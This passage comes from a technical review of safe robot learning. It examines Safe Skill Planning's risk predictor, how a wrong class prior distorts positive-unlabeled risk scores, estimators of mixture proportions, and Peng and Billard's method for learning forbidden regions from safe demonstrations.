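| 50% | 19.30 ± 9.33 | 7.96 ± 1.23 |
| 20% | 15.09 ± 10.56 | 6.17 ± 1.15 |
| 10% | 10.06 ± 6.79 | 4.94 ± 0.88 |

With a tenth of the data, the mean falls by 57% on Ant and by 44% on Hopper. The runs on Ant vary so much that only the drop on Hopper is statistically clear. At that level, Safe Skill Planning scores below all three baselines on both robots, including SMBPO, which uses no demonstrations at all. With half the data, it still has a higher mean than Recovery RL on both. (The baselines that use demonstrations had the full set.)

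So the system depends on a fairly large supply of demonstrations, which is awkward for a method promoted mainly for working when violations are scarce. But the experiment does not show whether the risk predictor or the skill model needs them. A smaller set contains fewer violations for the predictor and fewer examples for the skill model, which may then produce clumsier movements. Removing only the violations and keeping the safe runs would directly test how much the predictor depends on those violations.

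### Predicted risk and actual falls

To examine the search itself, Zhang and Guo also recorded one in every hundred searches during training and tracked the predicted risk of the sampled skills from round to round. The risk fell on all four robots. It settled at a low level within four rounds on Ant and Cheetah, but needed more rounds on Hopper. On Humanoid it also dropped substantially. The preprint reports a similar finding from 100 randomly chosen states per robot.

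The falling curves confirm that the search minimises predicted risk, which is reasonable to check. But the search keeps whatever the predictor scores lowest, so predicted risk would fall even if the predictor were wrong. Even a network with random weights would very probably produce a falling curve. The journal version also divides each curve by its starting value, so a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 looks the same as one from 0.004 to 0.001.

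The missing measurements are the predictor's accuracy and calibration. Accuracy means how well it separates decisions that end in a violation from those that don't, on data it was not trained on. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the decisions to which it assigns a risk of 0.3 lead to a violation. The search can work without calibration, but using the same predictor as an alarm or to set a maximum acceptable risk requires it.

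In a simulator, one could easily save the robot's state just before a decision, have it try each of the 512 sampled skills from there, and count the falls. That would show whether the 64 skills with the lowest predicted risk are safer than the other 448. It would also show how well the predictor estimates risk before it has any online data, when every skill it has trained on came from the skill prior.

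## The class prior: what it changes and why the data may not reveal it

Zhang and Guo do not report the value of π they used for Safe Skill Planning's risk predictor. A wrong π distorts the predicted risks in a particular way, so how much this omission matters depends on how a system uses those risks.

### How π enters the score

Write $P$ for the predicted probability that an example is positive. With the logarithmic loss that Zhang and Guo use, the contribution of a single point $x$ to the PU loss is

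$$-\pi p_p(x)\log P - \big(p_u(x) - \pi p_p(x)\big)\log(1-P),$$

where $p_p$ is the density of the labelled positives and $p_u$ the density of the unlabelled set. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training can minimise this at every point separately, and the minimum lies at

$$P(x) = \pi\,\frac{p_p(x)}{p_u(x)}.$$

If π is correct, this is Bayes' rule. If $\pi p_p(x)$ exceeds $p_u(x)$, the loss keeps falling as $P$ approaches 1, so the score saturates at 1. The density ratio is estimated from the data, but the engineer sets π, and minimising the loss cannot correct a wrong value.

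Suppose the positives are unsafe state-action pairs, and the engineer drew the positive and unlabelled sets independently. Region A of the state-action space holds 2% of the unlabelled pairs and 10% of the positives, so its predicted risk is π × 0.10/0.02 = 5π, where π is the class prior. Region B holds 4% of the unlabelled pairs and 8% of the positives, so its predicted risk is 2π.

| π supplied | Score in A | Score in B |
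|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first three rows, A scores 2.5 times as high as B, so a planner that picks the less risky of two actions makes the same choice each time. But an alarm with a threshold of 0.3 sounds in neither region at π = 0.05, only in A at 0.10, and in both at 0.20. At π = 0.50 the ranking is lost too, because both scores have reached their maximum.

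Safe Skill Planning compares skills only for the next decision, so in the ideal case it tolerates a moderately wrong π. A planner that ranks longer plans lacks this tolerance. Suppose one route requires one decision in A and another requires three in B, and the planner treats the risks as independent. At π = 0.05, the route through A has a risk of 0.25 and the route through B has a risk of 1 − 0.90³ = 0.27. At π = 0.10, the risks are 0.50 and 0.49, so the planner switches to the route through B. Changing π can also change the ranking if the planner subtracts a multiple of the risk from the expected reward.

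A system that needs only the order of single decisions could do without π altogether. Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, show how to recover the risk from an ordinary classifier that learns to tell labelled positives from unlabelled examples. If its output is $\tau(x)$, and there are $n_p$ positives and $n_u$ unlabelled examples, then

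$$P(x) = \pi\,\frac{n_u}{n_p}\,\frac{\tau(x)}{1-\tau(x)}.$$

With 1,000 positives and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, region A contains 100 positives and 200 unlabelled pairs. So τ is 1/3, the odds τ/(1 − τ) are 1/2, and the risk is again 5π. An engineer who stores τ can change π later without retraining. But a large network can memorise the hidden positives as unlabelled, which the PU loss is meant to prevent.

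π also affects how a real network trains, and the floor in the non-negative loss does not protect against a value that is far too high. At π = 0.50, each unit of loss for the target "negative" in A lowers the negative-class part by 0.03, while each unit outside A and B raises it by 0.53. In principle, a network could call everything unsafe and offset the added loss with an extreme enough score in A, so that the floored loss falls towards zero. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) proposes a replacement for the floor that is intended to stay stable when π is moderately wrong. That could help training, but the risk in A would still be 5π, so the scale would still be missing.

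### Why several values of π fit the same data

Suppose the unlabelled set contains 100,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are in A. If π = 0.05, 5,000 unlabelled pairs are unsafe, and 500 of them are in A, which holds 10% of the positives. If π = 0.10, A contains 1,000 unsafe pairs. If π = 0.20, all 2,000 pairs in A are unsafe. The recorded data are the same in all three cases because nobody recorded which unlabelled pairs are unsafe. π = 0.25 is impossible because it would require 2,500 unsafe pairs in A, which has only 2,000 pairs.

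The class prior π is not identifiable because, as Bekker and Davis point out, few labels can mean either that positives are rare or that they are seldom labelled. In a robot's log, few crashes could mean that the robot rarely took risks, or that it took many and seldom crashed.

The construction is general. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, show that one can always reassign some of the positives, a share γ of the population, to the negative class:

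$$p_u = (\pi-\gamma)\,p_p + (1-\pi+\gamma)\,p_n', \qquad p_n' = \frac{\gamma\,p_p + (1-\pi)\,p_n}{1-\pi+\gamma}.$$

The new negative class $p_n'$ is a perfectly valid distribution, so $\pi - \gamma$ fits the data as well as π does. Jain and colleagues prove that the values that fit form an interval from zero up to

$$\pi_{\max} = \inf_x \frac{p_u(x)}{p_p(x)},$$

the lowest density ratio found anywhere among the positives. In the example this is 0.20, provided that no other region has a lower ratio than A. Without further assumptions, this upper bound is all that even unlimited data can provide.

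Getting a single value for π requires an assumption about the negative class, for which there is no sample. The usual assumption is irreducibility, meaning that the negative class is not a mixture containing the positive class. This rules out every reassignment of the kind above, so π equals $\pi_{\max}$.

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, prove a result that makes the assumption easier to judge for risk data:

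$$\sup_x \Pr(\text{positive}\mid x) = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\max}}.$$

Irreducibility therefore holds exactly when the true risk gets arbitrarily close to 1 somewhere. If the most dangerous region in the example is unsafe only half the time, π is 0.10, but a method that assumes irreducibility will estimate it as 0.20. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) expresses this error as $(1-\pi)\beta$, where β is the largest weight the positive distribution can have as a component of the negative distribution. Here β is 1/9, so the error is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.10.

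Irreducibility can hold even when no region contains only positives. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two Gaussian distributions with different means, where the positive distribution's variance is at least as large as the other's. If a robot's tilt followed this pattern, with larger tilts on average for unsafe decisions, the risk would approach 1 at extreme tilts without ever reaching it. But extreme tilts are rare, so an estimator might need a huge amount of data to find the bound. Yao and colleagues note that convergence can be arbitrarily slow under irreducibility alone.

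Stronger assumptions guarantee faster convergence. The anchor set assumption requires a region that contains a nonzero share of the positives and no negatives. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, relax this to what they call separability, which replaces the region with a smooth function that is close to its minimum for the average negative and clearly higher for the average positive. The strongest common assumption is that the classes do not overlap, so the share of unlabelled examples that resemble the positives is π.

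### Whether risk data contain a region of near-certain danger

Yao and colleagues point out that nobody can check irreducibility from the data, because there are no known negatives. An engineer has to judge it from knowledge of the robot.

The assumption is plausible for a simulated robot whose state description is complete. Once the robot has tipped too far to recover, every action leads to a fall, so every pair in that region is unsafe. The assumption is less plausible for a robot that observes its surroundings through a camera. If the camera cannot show how slippery the floor is, even the worst-looking situation may end well a third of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in marketing, where no list of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. They also discuss under-reported health conditions. A robot log has a similar defect if it misses some violations in every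 region. If it has a 70% chance of recording each violation, the probability of a *recorded* violation never exceeds 0.7.

When the safe class is the positive one, irreducibility requires some region to be almost entirely safe. Slow movement in open space would probably qualify, so the assumption is easier to defend in this case.

However, a suitable region does not help unless the labelled positives are also a fair sample. In states where the robot is already tipping over, Safe Skill Planning's ten-step rule labels practically all the pairs and leaves none in the unlabelled set. The density ratio there is zero, so the estimated share of positives in the unlabelled set would also be zero. Putting the labelled pairs back into the unlabelled set does not solve the problem. If 500 of 100,000 pairs have labels, the ratio in those states becomes exactly 500/100,000, and the estimate of π is 0.5%,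 the share that was already labelled. Both estimates imply that the log contains no near misses, which were the reason for using PU learning.

The estimators measure how much of the unlabelled set looks like the labelled positives, so they do not count near misses that look different from the last moments before a fall. Under the loss, too, the value of π changes the ideal score only in states that both sets contain. The ideal score is 1 for any positive π in states that occur only among the labelled pairs, and 0 in states that occur only among the unlabelled pairs.

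Knowing the risk in A can replace the irreducibility assumption. Suppose an engineer restarts a simulator from a sample of the pairs in A and finds that half are unsafe. Zhu and colleagues' result then gives π = 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Their algorithm discards a random half of the unlabelled pairs in A, runs any existing estimator on the remaining 99,000 pairs, and multiplies the result by 0.99, the share it kept. If the engineer knows only that the risk in A is at most 0.7, the algorithm keeps 70% of those pairs and returns 0.14, which is still too high but closer than 0.20. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid upper bound on the risk never makes the estimate worse in the limit of unlimited data.

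Yao and colleagues take another approach, called regrouping, which reassigns a small set of negatives that look like positives to the positive class so that the redefined classes satisfy the anchor set assumption. If π = 0.10 in the example, counting all of A as positive would give 0.11 instead of 0.20. But the formula for the redefined positive class contains π, so a practical version has to approximate it. Since the data fit 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 equally well, no method that uses only these data can be right in all three cases.

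If a simulator is available, the most direct way to estimate π is to test a random sample of the unlabelled pairs. With 500 tests and a true π of 0.10, the standard error would be about 0.013. The engineer would first have to decide whose later actions count in the test. The same question applies when using an estimator, but it is easier to miss there.

### How the estimators find the bound

The main methods all estimate $\pi_{\max}$. Ramaswamy and colleagues subtract a candidate share of the positive class from the unlabelled data and check whether the remainder could be a distribution. In the example, subtracting a share of 0.25 would leave region A with a negative number of pairs. They avoid estimating densities by representing each data set as an average vector, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two examples are. They then compute the distance from the remainder's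 vector to the nearest vector that a distribution over the observed examples could produce. In theory, this distance is zero for shares up to $\pi_{\max}$ and rises beyond it.

With finite data, the point where the distance starts to rise is blurred, so the method needs a threshold for how steep a slope counts as a rise. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose two rules for setting it and call the resulting versions KM1 and KM2. On five of six standard data sets, with samples of 400 to 3,200 examples, these versions roughly matched or beat rival methods. The reported errors are averages over several true values of π, so they do not show how well the method works when positives are rare.

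AlphaMax, the method of Jain and colleagues, tries values of π from 0.01 to 0.99 and computes how well the best split with that share fits the data. The fit should stay level up to the bound $\pi_{\max}$ and then worsen, so the method picks the value where the curve bends. Because densities are hard to fit when examples have many features, Jain and colleagues first replace each example with a single number, the output of a classifier that separates positives from unlabelled examples. They prove that the ideal classifier leaves $\pi_{\max}$ unchanged and that any other reduction may raise it but cannot lower it. A weak classifier therefore tends to produce an overestimate.

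Best bin estimation, from Garg and colleagues, also starts with such a classifier but then only counts. For each threshold, it divides the share of held-out unlabelled examples that score above it, $q_u$, by the share of held-out positives that do, $q_p$. If $q_n$ is the corresponding share of negatives, then

$$\frac{q_u}{q_p} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{q_n}{q_p}.$$

Apart from sampling error, this ratio is never below π, and it equals π if no negative example scores above the threshold. The method picks the threshold with the lowest ratio after adding a margin for sampling error, so that it does not choose a threshold with only a few examples above it.

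Garg and colleagues also combine this with classifier training in a procedure called $(TED)^n$. Each round removes the highest-scoring unlabelled examples, in proportion to the current estimate of the share of positives, trains the classifier with the rest as negatives, and then estimates the share again. The table gives the average absolute errors they report when half of the unlabelled examples are positive.

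| Task | $(TED)^n$ | Best bin | AlphaMax | KM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 against 7 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews, good against bad | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.070 | – |

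Best bin and AlphaMax had an advantage in this comparison because Garg and colleagues used fully labelled data to decide when to stop training their classifier. A real user would not have such data. The error also depends heavily on the quality of the classifier. The two CIFAR-10 rows use a convolutional network, which is suited to images. When a plain network replaces it on the five-against-five task, the error of $(TED)^n$ rises from 0.026 to 0.225.

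These errors would be serious for risk data. An error of 0.09 is tolerable when π is 0.5, but it would nearly triple every predicted risk if π were 0.05. The errors may well be smaller when π is small, but these figures do not show whether they are.

Having few labelled violations makes the estimate even less reliable. With 250 labelled positives and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, region A would contain about 25 positives and 200 unlabelled pairs. Chance variation in those counts alone gives the ratio of 0.20 a standard error of about 0.04. With only 25 labelled positives in total, A would contain two or three, and the estimate would be nearly useless. Garg and colleagues choose a bin using a much wider formal margin, about ±0.3 at 90% confidence even with 250 positives. Their method would therefore probably select a larger and less pure bin, which biases the estimate upwards.

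Labelling errors also push the estimate up. The ten steps before a fall may include harmless decisions if a later action caused the fall. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) analyses positives that contain some negatives. If only 80% of the labelled pairs are truly unsafe, the bound of 0.20 corresponds to a π of 0.16. Recovering both that percentage and π from the data requires irreducibility in both directions, so there must also be a region where almost every decision is safe.

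An engineer can't confirm an estimate of the class prior by checking that several estimators agree. They all estimate the same bound, so if the risk never approaches 1, they can agree on the same wrong value.

### When the labelled pairs leave the pool

The estimates above assume that the unlabelled set represents the whole population. In one-sample data it does not, because it excludes the labelled positives. Wang and colleagues call the resulting mismatch internal label shift. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 pairs are risky and that 60% of the risky pairs are labelled, so $c$ = 0.6. Removing those 3,000 labelled pairs leaves 97,000, of which 2,000 are risky, so the proportion of risky pairs in the unlabelled set, $\bar\pi$, is 2.06%.

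If an engineer nevertheless uses the two-sample loss with π = 0.05, the ideal score for a pair whose true risk is $r$ becomes

$$\frac{r\,(1-c\pi)}{1-cr}.$$

A true risk of 0.25 becomes 0.29, and a true risk of 0.50 becomes 0.69. Any true risk above 0.64 becomes 1. Setting π to 2.06% instead gives the probability that a *leftover* pair is risky, which is 0.29 for a true risk of 0.50. Neither value of π makes the ordinary two-sample loss return the true risk.

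The correction by Wang and colleagues changes the weights in the loss:

$$R = \pi R_p^+ - (1-c)\,\pi R_p^- + (1-c\pi)\,\bar R_u^-.$$

Here $\bar R_u^-$ is the mean loss on the leftover pairs when they are treated as negative. The subtracted term is smaller than in the two-sample loss because only a fraction $1-c$ of the positives remain unlabelled in the pool. Once π is known, $c$ can be calculated from the counts, which here give 3,000/(0.05 × 100,000) = 0.6. Using the adjusted loss is equivalent to putting the labelled positives back into the pool.

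In their experiments, the correction generally raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. The accuracy of one method, VPU, rose from 56.4% to 77.5% on a version of ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished categories. Another method, Dist-PU, fell from 73.5% to 72.6% on the harder version of CIFAR-10, but that drop is well within the variation between runs.

The results for the non-negative loss are the most relevant to risk prediction. The table compares accuracy with AUC, which is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative and so depends only on the ranking.

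| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, easier version | 82.0% | 85.5% | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, harder version | 74.3% | 77.7% | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| ImageNette | 75.6% | 76.5% | 0.866 | 0.839 |

The correction improved accuracy in all three cases, but the ranking stayed about the same or got slightly worse. This fits the formula above, in which the shift inflates the scores but preserves their order until they saturate. With the unbiased loss, however, AUC on the harder version of CIFAR-10 rose from 0.765 to 0.852. So a system that uses the non-negative loss and only ranks actions may gain nothing from the correction, while an alarm with a fixed threshold probably needs it.

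If 500 of Safe Skill Planning's 100,000 demonstration pairs had labels and π were 0.05, $c$ would be 0.1, and a true risk of 0.50 would become 0.52, a negligible shift. The shift would be larger if there were few near misses, because $c$ would be closer to 1. But these figures assume that the labels are a random sample of the unsafe pairs. The ten-step rule also departs much further from the theory than the missing correction does.

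### How π changes as the policy improves

A robot that is learning gradually gets into danger less often, so π falls. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, study data in which π changes to a new value π′ while the density of each class stays the same. One of their examples is a disease that becomes more common during an epidemic. By Bayes' rule, the odds of every prediction then change by the factor

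$$\frac{\pi'(1-\pi)}{\pi(1-\pi')}.$$

If π falls from 0.10 to 0.02, a score of 0.50 should become 0.16.

Mielniczuk and colleagues estimate π′ by comparing average vectors of the kind that KM2 uses. Under their assumption, the distance between an unlabelled set's average vector and the positive class's is proportional to the set's share of negatives. If the new unlabelled set is 1.089 times as far away as the old one, then π′ = 1 − 1.089(1 − π), which is 0.02 when π = 0.10. The method needs the old π, which they estimate with KM2 in their experiments, so an error in that estimate also affects π′. If KM2 returned the bound of 0.20 instead of the true 0.10, the new estimate would be 0.13 instead of 0.02.

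For a robot, though, rescaling the scores in this way may be a mistake. A disease causes its symptoms, whereas a robot's state and action come before the violation. If the state description is complete and the meaning of "unsafe" is fixed, an action is as dangerous from a given state after the policy improves as it was before. The robot reaches that state less often. The densities of both classes change along with π, and an old risk score remains correct without adjustment.

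The danger arises if the system retrains its predictor on new data but keeps the old π. Safe Skill Planning adds online data to the demonstrations, and Zhang and Guo do not mention updating π. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 demonstration pairs are unsafe, but only 2% of a million online pairs are. Then 2.7% of the combined pairs are unsafe. If the samples were representative, a predictor that still used π = 0.10 would overstate every risk by a factor of about 3.7 and give a score of 1 wherever the true risk exceeded 0.27.

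This does little harm as long as the search can find skills with a lower risk. But the choice of skill matters most when the robot is already in trouble, and every available skill may then have a risk above 0.27. In that case, the predictor would score a skill with a 30% chance of a fall the same as one with a 90% chance.

### Choosing a model without known negatives

An engineer who trains several risk predictors, perhaps with different values of π, needs a way to choose between them. Wang and colleagues found that many PU methods make this choice using validation data with labelled negatives, which a real user of PU learning would not have. They examined two measures that need only positive and unlabelled examples.

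Proxy accuracy, for two-sample data, is

$$2\pi \times (\text{share of positives accepted}) + (\text{share of unlabelled examples rejected}),$$

where "accepted" means that the model classifies an example as positive. On average this equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks models correctly if π is correct. For one-sample data, the second term has to include the labelled positives.

A wrong π can change which predictor scores highest. Suppose one predictor flags 80% of the unsafe validation pairs and 20% of the unlabelled ones, while a more cautious predictor flags 50% and 12%. At π = 0.10, their proxy accuracies are 0.96 and 0.98, so the cautious predictor scores higher. At π = 0.20, they are 1.12 and 1.08, so it scores lower. The engineer cannot use proxy accuracy to find the right π, because the measure itself depends on π.

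Proxy AUC is the share of positive-unlabelled pairs in which the positive gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Hidden positives in the unlabelled set move this figure closer to one half, but they shrink the distance by the same factor for every model, so the ranking of the models stays correct on average. Proxy AUC can be computed without π for both one-sample and two-sample data.

Proxy AUC also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. On the easier version of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used it to select a model trained with P3MIX-E. The model ranked examples well, with a true AUC of 0.926, but its threshold was useless, and its accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time. Such a model might work well in a planner that only compares actions, but it would fail as an alarm, which needs a working threshold.

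Even for a planner, proxy AUC may measure the wrong ability. The AUC compares pairs from the whole log, so a predictor can score well by telling tilted robots from upright ones. Safe Skill Planning needs a predictor that can compare different skills in the *same* state, and that ability needs a separate test.

Both measures are also reliable only if the labelled validation positives are typical of all positives. If they all come from the last ten steps before a fall, a predictor that detects only those steps will score well on either measure, however many near misses it fails to detect.

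## Learning forbidden regions from safe robot demonstrations

Safe Skill Planning needs recorded violations, which a careful demonstrator doesn't provide. Peng and Billard's alternative, Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL), infers what the demonstrator was avoiding by comparing safe demonstrations with the unlabelled states visited by a policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator. Safe states are the positive class, so π is the share of safe states among those the policy visits.

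PUCL classifies states as allowed or forbidden instead of estimating the probability that an accident will follow. It assumes that a fixed rule determines whether each state, or each state-action pair, is allowed, and it treats entering a forbidden state as the safety violation.

### Why a higher reward suggests a broken rule

The underlying argument comes from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018). If a demonstrator always takes the best route that the rules allow, any route that the robot could physically follow and that earns more reward than the demonstrated one must break a rule. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but there is a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. A learner that doesn't know about the lion can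 still infer from the detour that it should avoid the lower bridge.

The argument shows that a trajectory breaks a rule somewhere, but not where. Suppose a robot has to move its hand to a point 60 cm away, and a wedge-shaped obstacle crosses the direct line between 25 cm and 35 cm. The wedge ends in a point 20 cm to the left of the line and extends much further to the right. The demonstrator takes the shortest safe route, which goes around the tip and is 72.1 cm long. If the reward is minus the distance travelled, the reward is −60 for the direct route and −72.1 for the demonstrator's. The direct route has the higher reward, so it must break a rule, but only 10 of its 60 cm are inside the wedge. The other 50 cm are safe states, so π is 5/6 for this route.

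The inference requires the engineer to know the reward, which must include everything the demonstrator cared about apart from the hidden rule. If a person took a detour out of habit, or to avoid straining a cable, the method would invent a forbidden region to explain it. The demonstrations must also be safe and close to the best possible. PUCL allows for a shortfall δ, so that a demonstration $\tau_D$ satisfies

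$$(1-\delta)\, r(\tau^*) \le r(\tau_D),$$

where $r$ is the total reward and $\tau^*$ is the best safe trajectory. The robot's movements have to be deterministic too, or a policy could beat the demonstrator by luck. Finally, the method can discover a rule only if breaking it pays. An obstacle far from any rewarding route leaves no trace in the data.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) measured how often the inference holds in five simulated walking and running tasks. They trained a model of each robot's motion on safe demonstrations and used it to simulate 24-step variations on the demonstrator's actions. They kept the variations whose predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after the last step, was higher than the demonstrator's. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of these broke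 the hidden rule at some point. The inference was therefore usually right about whole trajectories, even though both the motion model and the reward estimate were imperfect.

Between 75% and 100% of the states in those trajectories were forbidden, far more than in the wedge example. But the violations could take time to appear. In a task that forbids a robot from going past a certain position, none of the trajectories broke the rule at the first step, and 83% were breaking it at the last. A learner that treated every state in these trajectories as forbidden would mislabel most of the early ones.

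### How the algorithm selects forbidden states

PUCL starts with a random policy, a random classifier and an empty memory, then repeats these steps:

1. Update the policy to earn reward while avoiding the states that the classifier currently forbids.
2. Run the policy from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
3. Keep a trajectory τ only if $(1-\delta)\,r(\tau) \ge r(\tau_D)$, where $\tau_D$ is the demonstration with the same start.
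4. For each state in the remaining trajectories, compute the average distance to its $k$ nearest demonstrated states.
5. Put every state whose average distance exceeds a threshold $d_r$ into a set of "reliable infeasible" states.
6. Expand this set by adding, from each trajectory, the state closest to it.
7. Train the classifier with the demonstrated states as safe, and the reliable infeasible states from this and earlier rounds as forbidden.
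8. Save this round's reliable infeasible states in the memory.

Step 3 filters by reward because each round trains the policy only briefly. A half-trained policy may visit safe states and still earn little reward. Adding those states to the forbidden set would make the next policy avoid them, and it might do even worse.

The filter's formula works only when rewards are positive, but the reward in the reaching tests is the negative of the distance travelled. The 3D task uses δ = 0.03. For the wedge, the formula therefore accepts any route up to 72.1/0.97 = 74.3 cm, including safe routes slightly longer than the demonstrator's 72.1 cm. A margin in the intended direction would accept only routes shorter than about 70 cm. The code may handle this differently, but the published filter is too loose for that task.

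For step 4, Peng and Billard recommend setting $k$ between 1 and 3, because successive states in a demonstration are nearly identical. They used $k = 1$ in the reaching tests, so the score was the distance to the nearest demonstrated state.

The expansion in step 6 helps when a demonstrator passes very close to an obstacle. Every state selected in step 5 is at least $d_r$ from the demonstrations, so the classifier could leave a strip of the obstacle unmarked, which the extra states are meant to fill. The formula has to exclude states already in the set, because they are at distance zero and would always be the closest, but it omits this condition. The procedure doesn't check that the added states are forbidden.

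The memory prevents what Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. Once the policy learns to avoid an area, its new trajectories no longer go there, so a classifier trained only on the latest data may start classifying the area as safe again. But the memory also makes mistakes permanent. Because the demonstrations never change, no later round can remove a safe state that the algorithm has put in the forbidden set.

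Step 7 is ordinary supervised training with a cross-entropy loss. The uncertain part of PUCL is choosing which unlabelled states to treat as negatives, which happens in steps 3 to 6.

Peng and Billard tried two kinds of policy. One learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each forbidden state and a penalty weight that adjusts automatically. The other uses dynamical system modulation, which starts from a simple policy that heads straight for the goal. Near the edge of a forbidden region, it multiplies the velocity towards the edge by $1 - 1/\Gamma$ and the velocity along it by $1 + 1/\Gamma$, where Γ falls to 1 at the edge. The robot therefore stops moving inwards and slides around the region. Modulation provably keeps the robot out of any region the classifier forbids, but the proof doesn't cover real obstacles that the classifier has missed. Modulation also works only for robots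 whose commands set velocities directly.

### Why PUCL does not assume SCAR

The wedge example shows why SCAR is a poor fit here. The demonstrator's and policy's paths overlap at little more than the start and the goal, and the demonstrator never visits most of the 50 cm of safe states on the direct line. Because those unvisited states have no labelled positives, training with the PU loss would classify them as forbidden whatever value of π the engineer chose.

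Peng and Billard therefore pick out reliable negatives first. This approach needs the classes to be cleanly separated, which they argue a deterministic rule guarantees. However, using a single distance threshold also requires the safe states that the policy visits to lie closer to the demonstrations than the forbidden ones do. If a demonstrator passes 2 cm from a cup and never goes near an empty corner of the table, no threshold can allow the corner and forbid the cup. PUCL thus replaces SCAR with an assumption about how well the demonstrations cover the safe region.

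The earlier version of Peng and Billard's method, in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), relied on SCAR. They trained a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states. Under SCAR, the classifier's output is the probability that a state is safe multiplied by $c$, the probability that a safe state is labelled. Instead of dividing the output by $c$, they lowered the decision threshold from 0.5 to $0.5c$.

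One of their test tasks suits this assumption well. A simulated robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 10, but hidden walls at $x = \pm 6$ cut off both sides of the circle. The reward-seeking policy follows much the same arcs as the expert between the walls and differs mainly by continuing through them.

The earlier paper suggests estimating $c$ as the classifier's highest output on a demonstrated state, or treating it as the user's belief about how densely constrained the space is. In the experiments, Peng and Billard tuned $c$ by hand, using thresholds of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in three tasks, which correspond to $c$ values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

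The lower value, 0.4, is impossible under the paper's assumptions. The published loss gives the demonstrations and the policy's states equal total weight, so $c = 1/(1+\pi)$, which is at least 0.5 because π is a proportion. The threshold of 0.2 is no longer an estimate of a class proportion, but it may be a sensible rule of thumb. It forbids a state if the policy visits it at least four times as often as the demonstrators do.

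### The maximum-entropy baseline

Peng and Billard compare both versions with maximum-entropy constraint learning (MECL), the method of Anwar and colleagues. MECL assumes that an expert picks an allowed trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, and never picks a forbidden one:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ allowed}]}{Z},$$

where β measures how strongly the expert favours reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Forbidding a high-reward trajectory that no expert took makes $Z$ smaller and the observed demonstrations more likely. In practice, each training step raises a network's safety score on the demonstrations and lowers it on the current policy's trajectories. An extra term favours calling states safe, so that the network explains the demonstrations with as few forbidden states as possible.

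MECL does not pick out the suspicious states within a trajectory. When the policy and the demonstrators visit the same safe state, one part of the update raises that state's score and the other lowers it. In their 2D test, Peng and Billard found that MECL forbade some of the demonstrated states.

Peng and Billard also question how Anwar and colleagues evaluated MECL. The original evaluation compared the reward and violations of the resulting policies, and MECL did better than a plain classifier. When Peng and Billard reran the original code on a simulated cheetah robot, they found that the two methods had learned forbidden regions with about the same accuracy. The plain classifier gave a score of 0.5 to states that both the expert and the policy visited, so the policy kept receiving penalties in safe states. Because the permitted total penalty was zero, the penalty weight kept growing and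 the policy received less reward. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.2 raised the reward to MECL's level. An evaluation of a learned rule therefore has to examine the rule itself as well as the policy that follows it.

### What the tests found

PUCL's tests measure overlap and the unsafe rate. Overlap is the volume that is both truly forbidden and predicted to be forbidden, divided by the volume that is either, so a perfect map scores 1. The unsafe rate is the share of time steps at which the trained policy breaks the true rule.

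| Rule to learn | Demonstrations | Threshold $d_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2D position of a robot arm's hand | 4 | 0.12 |
| 3D position of a robot arm's hand | 10 | 0.03 |
| Velocity of the hand | 30 | 0.01 |
| Position of an 18-dimensional cheetah robot | 30 | 2.6, on standardised data |

In the 2D task, the hidden obstacle consists of two ellipses, and in the 3D task the robot must avoid tall cylinders. All the tests used simulated robots, and the demonstrators in the reaching tasks were reinforcement learning agents that knew the true rule. Over ten runs on each task, PUCL had a higher overlap than MECL and an unsafe rate close to zero by the end of training.

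It also beat a plain classifier that treated all the policy's states as forbidden. This is roughly the comparison missing from the tests of Safe Skill Planning, and it suggests that selecting reliable negatives helps. But the ten runs share the same demonstrations, so they do not show how much the result depends on which four or ten trajectories the demonstrator provided.

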